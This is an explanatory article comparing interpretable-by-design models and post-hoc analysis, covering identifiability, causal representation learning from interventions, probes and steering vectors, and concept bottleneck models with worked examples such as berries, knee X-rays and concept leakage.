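# Interpretable by design or explained afterwards: two routes to human-interpretable concepts in machine learning, and how they connect

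## What are the two routes, and why does neither yield human concepts automatically?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a caption, by computing a long series of intermediate numbers. Interpretable machine learning is the study of what those numbers mean and how to build or examine models so that people can follow them. Much of the field looks for concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as an object's colour or size, or the sentiment of a sentence. If people can describe a model's computation using concepts, they can check it and sometimes correct it.

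*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps of researchers. One builds inherently interpretable models, whose internal variables have a known meaning from the start, and then tries to make them perform well. The other trains the best-performing model it can and works out afterwards what happens inside, which is called post-hoc analysis. Researchers usually apply this analysis to foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks), such as large language models.

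Suppose a researcher has photographs of simple objects that differ only in size and in colour, which ranges from blue to red. On the first route, the researcher builds a model with two internal variables, one intended to represent colour and the other size. On the second, the researcher takes a network already trained to write captions and searches its thousands of internal numbers for colour and size. Both attempts can fail for the same mathematical reason, and both need something beyond the photographs to succeed.

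### Meaning by construction

The first route starts by assuming that unobserved quantities, called latent variables, helped to generate the data. Here the latent variables are colour and size, written Z = (Z₁, Z₂). A mixing function f turns them into the photograph X, a list of pixel values, so X = f(Z). The function mixes colour and size in the sense that most pixels depend on both. For example, enlarging a red object turns more pixels red. The researcher sees only X and has to recover Z without knowing f. The field of causal representation learning attempts this when the latent variables may also influence one another.

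In a model successfully designed to be interpretable, changing the variable for size makes the object larger without changing its colour. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, argue for this route partly because a post-hoc explanation may misdescribe what the model computes. They cite a proof that many explanation methods do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. But labelling a variable "size" does not make it represent size. Many modern image generators already have the form X = f(Z), and developers judge them by how realistic their output is. Moran and Aragam separate this goal, generation, from understanding, which means recovering the right Z and f. A model can reproduce the distribution of photographs perfectly with internal variables that represent neither colour nor size.

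### Explanation afterwards

A neural network computes in layers, each turning one vector of numbers into the next. The vector at a given layer for a given input is called an activation, written a below. Nobody assigned meanings to its entries, so analysts need tools to interpret them.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. The analyst runs labelled photographs through the network, records the activations a, and fits a formula such as σ(w·a + b), where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the formula predicts "red" well on new photographs, the activations contain information about colour that a weighted sum can extract, but the network may not use that information.

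A steering vector is used to change a network's behaviour. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the common method, which starts from differences between positive and negative examples. For the concept red, an analyst takes the average activation for red objects and subtracts the average for objects that are not red, which gives a vector v. The analyst then adds a multiple of v to the activation while the network runs and checks whether the captions shift towards red.

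Both tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode many human concepts as directions or linear subspaces of their activations. Its best-known early support came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. In these embeddings, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent only some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week in some language models. The weak version is well supported, but finding a linear representation of one concept in one model is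 no evidence that other concepts or models will have one.

A network can represent information using concepts other than the ones a person would try first, as an example from the same survey shows. Researchers trained a language model on move sequences from the board game Othello and then used linear probes to look for the state of the board. Probes for "white" against "black" stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours", meaning the stones of the player to move against the opponent's, reached 99%.

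The second route has the advantage of starting from a model that already works, but no one designed that model to represent concepts such as colour or size, let alone to represent them separately.

### The same photographs from different variables

Suppose that colour and size are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

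p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Its contour lines are circles, and a circle looks the same after a rotation. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

U₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and U₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2.

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so U has the same distribution as Z. A new mixing function that first undoes the rotation and then applies f turns U into the same photographs as before.

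Each new variable mixes colour and size, so neither matches a familiar human concept. A large red object with colour 1 and size 1 has U = (1.41, 0), and a small red one with colour 1 and size −1 has U = (0, −1.41). U₁ measures something like redness plus largeness. Yet a model built on U generates the same photographs with the same frequencies as the original model, so no number of further photographs would help anyone choose between the two. The same is true for a rotation by any other angle.

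Statisticians have known the linear form of this problem for decades as factor rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, but there are too few covariances to determine the mixing matrix. With two variables, the covariance matrix has three distinct numbers and the mixing matrix has four unknowns, so the rotation angle remains undetermined.

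Autoencoders have more freedom still. An autoencoder consists of an encoder e, which compresses a photograph into a short code, and a decoder d, which rebuilds the photograph from the code. Training minimises the average of ‖X − d(e(X))‖², the reconstruction error. Take any invertible map m, apply it after the encoder, and undo it before the decoder:

d(m⁻¹(m(e(X)))) = d(e(X)).

The reconstructions and the loss are the same as before. The map can be a rotation, but it can also be nonlinear. For instance, m(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ + z₁³) has the inverse (z₁, z₂ − z₁³), and if the original code held colour and size, the second entry of the new code changes whenever colour does. The argument assumes only that the networks are flexible enough to compute the altered maps. Requiring the codes to follow a standard Gaussian distribution would exclude this nonlinear map but not the rotation.

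The second route has the same difficulty. A language model computes the probability of the next word from dot products between a vector for the context and a vector for each candidate word. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that multiplying the word vectors by an invertible matrix A and the context vectors by the inverse transpose of A leaves every probability unchanged. A trained model has one fixed set of weights, but its predictions alone give no reason to prefer those coordinates over countless others.

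Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that probes and steering vectors respond differently to a change of coordinates. If each activation a becomes Aa, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become the inverse transpose of A times w to give the same readings. Suppose that v and w are both (1, 1) and that A stretches the first coordinate tenfold. The steering vector becomes (10, 1) and the probe becomes (0.1, 1), so they are now about 79 degrees apart, although the probe's readings have not changed. Where the architecture permits such a stretch, which varies within a network, the angle between a probe and a steering vector depends on the coordinates rather than on the function the model computes.

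### Two impossibility results

When the mixing is linear, the problem comes from the Gaussian distribution, which has circular contours. If the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, and the linear mixing is invertible, the data determine the variables up to their order and scale. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to recover them.

When the mixing is nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify the hidden causes. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. Suppose there are two measurements, the brightness of a photograph (x₁) and the amount of red in it (x₂). One solution keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with its percentile among all photographs with the same x₁. The percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every level of brightness,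 so they are independent of brightness. Brightness, a raw measurement, therefore qualifies as one of the hidden independent causes, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. Applying any smooth invertible map to x₁ and x₂ first, then repeating the construction, gives another equally good solution.

The result assumes that nothing is known about the latent variables except that they are independent, that the mixing can be any invertible function, and that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, with no time order or grouping.

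*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) made this point for deep learning. A representation is disentangled, in the usual informal sense, if changing one underlying factor changes only one of its entries. The paper proves that for any two or more independent latent variables with a joint density, infinitely many invertible maps leave their distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. This holds even when the variables are not Gaussian. For example, one can convert two independent uniform variables to Gaussians by matching percentiles, rotate the pair, and convert back. The results are again independent and uniform, but each now depends on both originals. A method given only the photographs cannot distinguish the two versions, so its output is entangled with respect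 to at least one of them.

Locatello and colleagues allowed that disentanglement might still work in practice, because real data might have structure that a well-chosen model happens to favour. To test whether existing methods benefit from such structure, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, using six methods, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and the regularisation mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without the true labels. For someone with unlabelled photographs, this is nearly as bad as disentanglement being impossible, because one of the 50 runs may have separated colour from size and there is no way to know which. Unlike the theorem, the experiment is only limited evidence about later designs, because it covers one family of autoencoders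 on simple images.

### Identifiability, exact and approximate

All these examples depend on whether a statistical model is identifiable, meaning that different parameter values always give different distributions of the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses determine it. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same distribution of tosses as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. Only the ratio is identifiable. A better fitting procedure could not recover μ and σ separately, because the model gives the same distribution for every pair with the same ratio.

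Exact identifiability is usually too much to ask. Nobody minds if a model measures size in inches where another uses centimetres. Theorems therefore promise identifiability up to an equivalence class, the set of solutions that the available evidence cannot tell apart. Three kinds recur:

| Recovery up to | What may still differ between two models that fit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affine maps | Any invertible linear mixture of the variables, plus a constant shift | One recovered variable is 2 × colour + size, the other is colour − size + 3 |
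| Blockwise maps | Any invertible scrambling within a group of variables, none between groups | Two variables jointly give hue and brightness, each depending on both; a third depends on size alone |
| Permutation and scaling | Only the order of the variables and their units, including sign | The first variable is −3 × size, the second is 0.5 × colour |

Many theorems for the nonlinear case allow slightly more ambiguity than the last row. They guarantee that each variable is recovered only up to an invertible function of itself, so a model may recover the cube of size instead of size.

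How useful a class is depends on the task. Affine recovery leaves colour and size mixed, but colour is still a weighted sum of the two recovered variables plus a constant. Three photographs with exact colour measurements are generally enough to determine the two weights and the constant. This linear relationship is also why a linear probe can succeed on coordinates that mean nothing by themselves. Rajendran and colleagues define a concept as a linear map on the latent space, and they regard some linear ambiguity as unavoidable because nobody observes that space directly.

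When two concepts never vary separately in the data, a method can often claim only blockwise recovery, which means recovering the concepts together. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe texts in which every change of sentiment comes with a change of topic. No method can recover sentiment alone from such texts, though it may recover the pair.

### Varied data, structure and labels

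To avoid the impossibility results, we have to drop one of their assumptions. According to *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), we can either restrict the mixing function or add constraints on the distribution of the latent variables.

Varied datasets do the latter. Datasets are called environments if they share a mixing function but differ in the distribution of their latent variables. In the example of the rotated pair U, suppose a second collection of photographs has colour variance 4 and size variance still 1. The covariance of U₁ and U₂ is half the variance of size minus half the variance of colour, which is now (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The rotated variables are independent in the first collection but dependent in the second, so requiring independence in both rules them out. Not every change in distribution helps, however. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would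 have stayed at zero and the rotation would not have been ruled out.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give the same intuition for nonlinear mixing, that each additional environment adds its own independence constraints. The proof they sketch needs more environments than latent variables, and in the simplest models it recovers only the squares of the variables. The order of observations in time can serve a similar purpose. These results assume unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) observes that the founding results on such auxiliary information do not establish how many samples are enough.

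Structural constraints restrict f instead. For example, one can assume that each latent variable has "anchor" features, measurements that depend on it and on no other latent variable. A rotation would destroy this pattern. Such constraints can easily be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the matrix of derivatives of f is orthogonal everywhere, f must be affine, which leaves no nonlinearity to model. On the second route, sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity in a comparable way, rewriting each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

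Of the three remedies, only labels supply the human meaning. Moran and Aragam warn that an identifiable variable may not be interpretable, and that even "size" may refer to physical size, file size or population size. A label ties the variable to one of these meanings. But labels can mislead when the labelled examples lack some combinations of properties. If every red object in the labelled photographs is also large, a probe for red may be detecting size, and a steering vector for red may enlarge the object. The photographs therefore need to include small red objects and large blue ones too. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a direction estimated from contrasting examples can pick up other factors that occur alongside the target.

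## What does causal representation learning guarantee, and what data does it need?

Causal representation learning relies mainly on varied datasets to escape the impossibility results. To see how this works when one latent variable influences another, suppose the photographs now show berries, which redden as they grow. A simple model of their size and colour is

Z₂ = ε₂ and Z₁ = Z₂ + ε₁,

where Z₂ is size and Z₁ is colour, both measured from their averages, and ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise terms with the standard Gaussian distribution. Equations of this kind, which compute each variable from its direct causes plus noise, form a structural causal model. Drawing an arrow from every cause to its effect gives the causal graph, here a single arrow from size to colour. The researcher now wants to recover this graph as well as the latent variables.

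An intervention replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. If a grower dyes the berries at random, colour gets the new equation Z₁ = ε₁. This is a perfect intervention, because it cuts colour off from all its causes. A treatment that only weakens the link from size to colour, say to Z₁ = 0.5·Z₂ + ε₁, is an imperfect intervention. Uneven watering intervenes on size by making it more varied, and colour changes as a result. Photographs taken after each intervention form a new environment.

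Interventions also reveal the direction of causation. Moran and Aragam explain that the joint distribution of two dependent variables factorises both as p(z₁)p(z₂|z₁) and as p(z₂)p(z₁|z₂), so in general even direct measurements of size and colour would not show which causes which. Interventions can settle this, because watering changes the colours but dyeing does not change the sizes, which indicates that size affects colour.

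### Labels instead of interventions

If the latent variables are independent within each collection of photographs, a label for the collection can be enough to identify them. Khemakhem, Kingma, Monti and Hyvärinen proved this in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* for the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE). The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and training keeps that distribution close to a fixed prior. In iVAE, the prior instead depends on an observed label u, such as the farm where the photograph was taken.

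The Gaussian case shows how the proof works. Suppose f is injective, so different latent values never give the same photograph, and each latent variable zᵢ is Gaussian with its own mean and variance on each farm. The log density of zᵢ is then a weighted sum of zᵢ and zᵢ² plus a constant, and only the weights and the constant differ between farms.

Take one farm as the baseline and ask how much more probable a photograph x is on farm u. The density of a photograph is the density of its latent values multiplied by a factor for how much f stretches or squeezes space at that point. Since f is the same on every farm, this factor cancels in the ratio:

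ln p_u(x) − ln p₀(x) = Σᵢ [αᵢ(u)·zᵢ + βᵢ(u)·zᵢ²] + c(u).

The left side depends only on the data. With d latent variables, the right side contains 2d unknowns (z₁, z₁², z₂, z₂² and so on), and each farm beyond the baseline gives one linear equation in them. Suppose there are 2d such farms, and their means and variances differ enough to make the equations independent. Then another model that fits the same photographs may use different weights, but its variables ẑᵢ and their squares must be linear combinations of the true zᵢ and zᵢ², plus constants.

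If ẑ₁ contained z₂², then ẑ₁² would contain z₂⁴, which is not among the quantities. If ẑ₁ contained both z₁ and z₂, then ẑ₁² would contain the product z₁z₂, which is not among them either. So ẑ₁ must be a multiple of one true variable plus a constant. For colour and size, this argument needs data from five farms.

The general theorem replaces the Gaussian with any exponential family, a class of distributions whose log-density is a weighted sum of fixed functions. As Moran and Aragam summarise it, the theorem guarantees that the variables can be recovered up to a linear transformation, and that each can be recovered separately when the family is rich enough. However, the berries violate its main assumption because larger ones are redder on every farm. The theorem also does not provide a causal graph.

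### One intervention for each latent variable

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proves a result for latent variables that influence one another. The result assumes that f is injective and differentiable, that the latent variables follow a linear structural causal model with Gaussian noise, that each intervention targets a single variable, and that every variable is targeted at least once. The researcher must know which dataset was collected without an intervention, but does not need to know which variable was targeted in each of the others, or to have before-and-after photographs of the same berry.

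Their proof also compares probabilities across datasets. Suppose watering raises the variance of size from 1 to 4. The stretching factor cancels as before, and so does everything about colour, because the equation for colour has not changed:

ln p_water(x) − ln p₀(x) = (3/8)·z₂² − ln 2.

How much more common a photograph became after watering therefore depends only on the size of the berry, which determines size up to its sign and unit. The same cancellation occurs for any latent variable that has no causes within the model, so the proof can start from those variables. For berries dyed at random, with colour variance 1, the comparison gives

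ln p_dye(x) − ln p₀(x) = ½(z₁ − z₂)² − ½z₁² = ½z₂² − z₁z₂.

Once size is known, this determines colour except for its unit and any size mixed into it. The dyed berries rule out such mixing, because among them colour is independent of size, whereas a mixture such as colour + 0.3 × size is not.

For a larger graph, Buchholz and colleagues show that the data determine f up to a linear map, working from causes to effects. They then separate the variables using an earlier theorem by Squires and colleagues for linear mixing. If all the interventions are perfect, the data determine the causal graph, and the latent variables up to order and scale.

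Counterexamples in the same paper show that the guarantee depends on the kind of intervention. With imperfect interventions, the data are enough to determine only which variables directly or indirectly cause which others. If every intervention changes only the noise of a variable that has causes, any causal graph fits the data. Interventions that fix a variable at one exact value are not enough either when the mixing is nonlinear. A researcher who does not know what an experiment did to the latent variables often cannot tell which of these cases applies.

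Buchholz and colleagues turned the theorem into a method by training a neural network to distinguish undisturbed samples from samples taken after an intervention. They gave its last layer the quadratic form of the log-ratios above, so that a perfect classifier would have to compute the latent variables one layer earlier. They scored the result by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each recovered variable with a true one and averages the strength of the correlations. A perfect score is 1. With five latent variables mixed nonlinearly into 100 measurements, the method scored 0.99 and an ordinary variational autoencoder scored 0.59. On rendered images of coloured balls whose coordinates were the latent variables, the method scored 0.87 with two balls, 0.94 with five and 0.89 with ten.

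These experiments met nearly all the assumptions and used a lot of data. Ten balls have 20 coordinates, which required 20 interventions with 25,000 images each, plus 500,000 undisturbed images. Identifiability did not guarantee that training would find the answer. The theorem covers interventions that change variances but not means when the mixing is linear, but the general version of the method scored only 0.05 in that case. The researchers attribute such failures to a loss function with many poor local solutions.

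### How many datasets, and who could collect them?

In both theorems, the number of datasets grows with the number of latent variables, because each latent variable adds unknowns and each dataset adds one comparison. If no dataset singles out either of two variables, another model can mix the two and fit the data equally well. For 1,000 latent variables, the Gaussian argument for iVAE uses 2,001 datasets and the interventional theorem uses 1,001. Buchholz and colleagues show that full recovery is not guaranteed with fewer than one intervention per variable, even when the mixing is linear.

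The main obstacle is carrying out the interventions, not collecting enough data. At 25,000 images each, 1,001 datasets come to about 25 million images, which is modest by the standards of foundation models. Software can rotate or recolour a photograph, but nobody can rerun the process that produced the internet's text with only the writers' sarcasm changed. People can filter existing text and images, but filtering differs from intervening. Selecting photographs of red berries also selects for large ones, whereas dyeing berries red does not change their sizes. Rajendran and colleagues note that most recent identifiability results rely on interventional data and that the latent space behind real data is typically very large. They therefore aim to recover only the concepts of interest rather than the whole latent space.

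Disturbing many variables at once can greatly reduce the number of datasets needed. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves that the number of environments need only grow logarithmically with the number of latent variables, even when the researcher does not know which variables each environment disturbs. The main condition is that, for any two variables, each is disturbed in some environment where the other is not. Thirteen environments can satisfy this for 1,000 variables if each variable is disturbed in a different set of six. The theorem also requires undisturbed data at two noise levels, and the ratio between the levels must differ from variable to variable.

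This result holds only for linear mixing, X = BZ, so it does not apply to raw pixels or words. Each of the thirteen environments would also have to disturb several hundred variables in the right combination. That is more plausible in biology, where Lee, Jin and Aragam point to experiments that edit several genes at once. Lee, Jin and Aragam also give error bounds for finite samples, which the field has mostly lacked. The only earlier bound they know of, for single-variable interventions, shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller error would need 10,000 times as much data.

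### A tunnel with five known causes

Researchers usually test these methods on data they have simulated to fit their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a physical device, a closed tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, light sensors, and two polarising filters that rotate. The five latent variables are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A computer sets all five, so their true values are known, and the researchers chose the settings from a causal model that met each method's requirements. The only part they did not control was the mixing function, which is the physics that turns the settings into images.

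The physics is simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the lamp's brightness, except where the camera is overexposed, and the light passing through the filters varies with the squared cosine of the angle between them. An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could recover all five settings, so the images contain enough information to identify them. Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to separate the effects of real noise from other causes of failure.

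Gamella and colleagues first tried the method of Buchholz and colleagues, with 10,000 images from each of six environments. It scored an MCC of 0.891 on simulated images but only 0.285 on real ones. Its estimate of the causal graph had 2.0 errors on average in the simulation and 7.6 on the real data, where five runs produced very different graphs. The theorem allows for noise that is added to the image independently of the latent variables, but in the tunnel the filter angles change the strength of the noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing. This conclusion is well supported, since the simulated and real tests differed mainly in that noise.

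The other two methods failed in ways that noise does not explain. CITRIS uses time sequences and labels showing which variable each intervention targeted. Its learned variables explained little of the variance in their assigned causes, with an average R² of 0.092 on real data and 0.120 in simulation. The third method extracts what several "views" of the same scene share, such as an image and a sensor reading. It recovered the lamp's colour but not the filter angles, even when one of the two views was an almost direct reading of the angle.

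Gamella and colleagues could not tell whether these two methods failed because of a violated assumption, the network architecture, the training or too little data, even though they had searched over many training settings, reproduced earlier synthetic results and consulted the methods' developers. They also left out the step of the original CITRIS procedure that selects models using the true latent variables, because nobody would have those in a real application. Their test is informative mainly when a method fails, because a method that fails with five causes and a lamp is unlikely to do better on street scenes. A method that passes the test might still fail on such scenes.

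*CausalVerse* (2025) reports a similar shortfall on realistic simulations that violate the methods' assumptions. Every method averaged below 0.6 on MCC. One contrastive method, which compares related examples, averaged 0.43 on MCC but 0.97 on R², which measures how well the true variables can be predicted from the whole representation. Its representation contained nearly all the information about the variables but did not separate them. This is expected, since the method's theory guarantees only blockwise recovery.

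*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) concludes that no single metric of identifiability is trustworthy in all cases. For example, the tunnel's settings were correlated, so a variable that captured one would also predict another to some extent.

### Genes, and what supporters make of the failures

Genomics comes closest to supplying the data that the theorems require. In a Perturb-Seq experiment, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt or activate chosen genes and then measure the activity of many genes in each cell. Each targeted gene provides one environment. Moran and Aragam describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that learns which latent variable each edit affects. If edits to several genes affect the same variable, biologists can investigate whether those genes share a function. However, the recovered variables can't be checked against the true ones, because no one knows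 the true latent variables of a cell.

The assumptions may also not hold in practice. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) argues that real experiments rarely disturb all the latent variables, so variation that no edit affects can dominate the representation and hide the effects of the edits. It proposes the more modest aim of separating the variables that respond to the edits from the background that does not.

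Rajendran and colleagues call the field "somewhat successful" in computer vision, robotics and genomics. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, add climate science and ecology, but write that researchers do not yet understand well what makes a recovered variable useful or how to evaluate it. Usefulness depends partly on the task, so an application can fail even where the theorem holds, if the theorem guarantees too little for that task. For example, a model that recovers the cube of a berry's weight is good enough for holding weight constant while studying something else, because berries with equal weights also have equal cubes. But it does not show how many grams watering adds on average.

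Supporters disagree about what the failures mean. Gamella and colleagues argue that the theory is already advanced but that researchers have neglected the engineering. They found little public, tested code, and small implementation choices drastically changed the results. They also see a conflict of interest when the inventors of a method produce the only data used to validate it.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, put more of the blame on the theory. Their criticism carries some weight because Schölkopf helped to found the field and co-authored the interventional theorem above. They write that the methods are confined to settings that fit their formalism, so they have succeeded empirically mostly on synthetic benchmarks. They see the lasting contribution as a set of principles for learning, for example that a change in conditions should alter only a few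 of a system's mechanisms. Such principles are easier to apply to large models, but without the theorems' assumptions they do not guarantee recovery of the right variables.

The tunnel results support both diagnoses. Better engineering might fix CITRIS, which failed even in the noise-free simulation. The method of Buchholz and colleagues worked until the images contained real noise, so engineering alone would not fix it. It needs a theorem that covers such noise, or at least one that bounds the error when an assumption is slightly wrong.

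### More concepts than dimensions

This theory also differs from work on language models in how many latent variables it allows. The theorems above assume no more latent variables than measurements, since otherwise f could not in general be inverted. Moran and Aragam point out that researchers who extract concepts from language models with learned dictionaries, as in sparse autoencoders, assume the opposite. Their dictionaries have many more entries than an activation has dimensions.

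Suppose, for example, that three concepts in a two-dimensional space have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) could mean that the third concept is present alone or that the first two are present together, and f has no inverse that could distinguish these cases. Dictionary methods resolve the ambiguity by favoring the explanation with the fewest active concepts, here the third one alone, whereas causal representation learning rules it out by assuming that f is injective. Moran and Aragam list extending the theory of causal representation learning to spaces with more concepts than dimensions as an open problem.

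## What happens when named concepts are built into a predictive model?

Causal representation learning tries to find hidden variables first and name them afterwards. When people already know which concepts matter for a task, they can start with the names instead, label those concepts in the training data and train a model to predict them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this older idea for deep networks.

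A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first part, g, turns an input x, such as a knee X-ray, into a list of concept scores, ĉ = g(x). These might measure how narrow the joint space is and how large any bone spurs are. The second part, f, turns the scores into a prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ), such as the severity of arthritis. The scores form a bottleneck because f receives no other information about the X-ray. An engineer can convert an ordinary network by giving one layer as many neurons as there are concepts and adding a penalty to the training loss when a neuron's output differs from the label for its concept. The model needs these labels only during training.

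Suppose severity runs from 0 to 3 and training has produced the formula

ŷ = 0.1 + 0.7 · narrowing + 0.5 · spurs.

For one X-ray, g gives a score of 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, so the predicted severity is 0.1 + 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.8. A radiologist checks the scores and sees that the apparent spurs are a flaw in the image. She sets the spur score to 0, and the prediction falls to 0.8. She does not have to retrain the model or know the right severity.

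This correction changes a number inside the model but not the knee itself, unlike an intervention in causal representation learning, which changes the system being modelled. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a mistaken swelling score can still improve the prediction.

### Training the two parts

In sequential training, the researcher first fits g to the concept labels and then fits f to the scores that g produces. In joint training, the researcher fits both parts at once by minimising

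prediction error + λ · concept error.

A small λ lets g distort the concepts when that improves the prediction. Independent training fits f to the true concept labels, although f will later receive g's imperfect scores.

Koh and colleagues compared all three with a standard network trained without concept labels. They used about 36,000 knee X-rays that radiologists had graded on ten concepts, and about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black.

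| Training | Knees: root-mean-square error in severity | Birds: species identified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, where radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the severity grade. On the bird task, it raised the error by 6 to 7 percentage points, but joint training removed most of that increase.

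Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their recorded values. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did best when they corrected all ten, because f had been trained on true values. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, correction slightly increased the error, because the scores no longer matched the concepts well. The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because they had cleaned the attributes by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was recorded as having them, so the simulated expert never made a mistake.

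The same experiments also compared the two routes. Linear probes on the standard networks predicted the knee concepts with an error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3%. Evidently, the networks trained only to grade knees or name birds had not represented all these concepts in a form that a weighted sum could recover. These were small networks trained for one task, so the result is weak evidence about foundation models.

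### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for models that are interpretable by design in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it could replace that model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and a judge or doctor cannot tell which cases those are.

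Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. For many datasets, a large number of different models are about equally accurate, and she reasons that a large enough set of them probably includes one that people can understand. In one of her examples, a short list of if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

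This evidence is strongest where the inputs are already meaningful, such as age and prior offences. A pixel means nothing by itself, so someone has to choose the concepts and may leave out information that the prediction needs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of designs, gives such omissions as the reason bottlenecks often lose accuracy. Some bottleneck models avoid the loss by giving f a second input that bypasses the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), removing this bypass can substantially reduce their accuracy. Rudin's argument makes it plausible that an accurate and interpretable model exists, but it does not identify the concepts that model would use.

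Good concepts can also improve accuracy, because their labels are extra training information. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the label depends on the input only through k concepts, every relationship is linear, and the input has d dimensions. With many training examples, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

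where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the label and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1 = 0.1. If the concept labels are much noisier, with σ_C² = 4, the bound rises to 0.8 and most of the advantage may disappear. On the knees, a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it.

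Whether interpretability reduces accuracy therefore depends on the task and the concepts. It also depends on whether an accurate bottleneck model uses the concepts as people understand them, which it often does not.

### Concept leakage

A concept score can usually take any value between 0 and 1, even when the concept is simply present or absent. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 may both mean "spur present", but f can treat them differently, so the scores can also carry information from g to f that has nothing to do with spurs, which is called concept leakage.

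Suppose that half of a hospital's X-rays come from a specialist clinic and half from a general ward, and that half the patients in each place have bone spurs. Only the clinic patients with spurs have severe arthritis. The clinic's scanner leaves a mark on its images, so g can detect where an image comes from. Joint training might then lead g to give these scores:

| Patient | Score for "bone spur" | Severe arthritis? |
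|---|---|---|
| Clinic, spur | 0.9 | Yes |
| Ward, spur | 0.7 | No |
| Either place, no spur | 0.3 | No |

If scores above 0.5 count as spurs, the concept predictions are perfect. If f predicts severe arthritis for scores above 0.8, its predictions are perfect too. But the explanation "severe because of a bone spur" leaves out the scanner. And if a radiologist confirms a ward patient's spur by setting the score to 1, this correction makes f wrongly predict severe arthritis.

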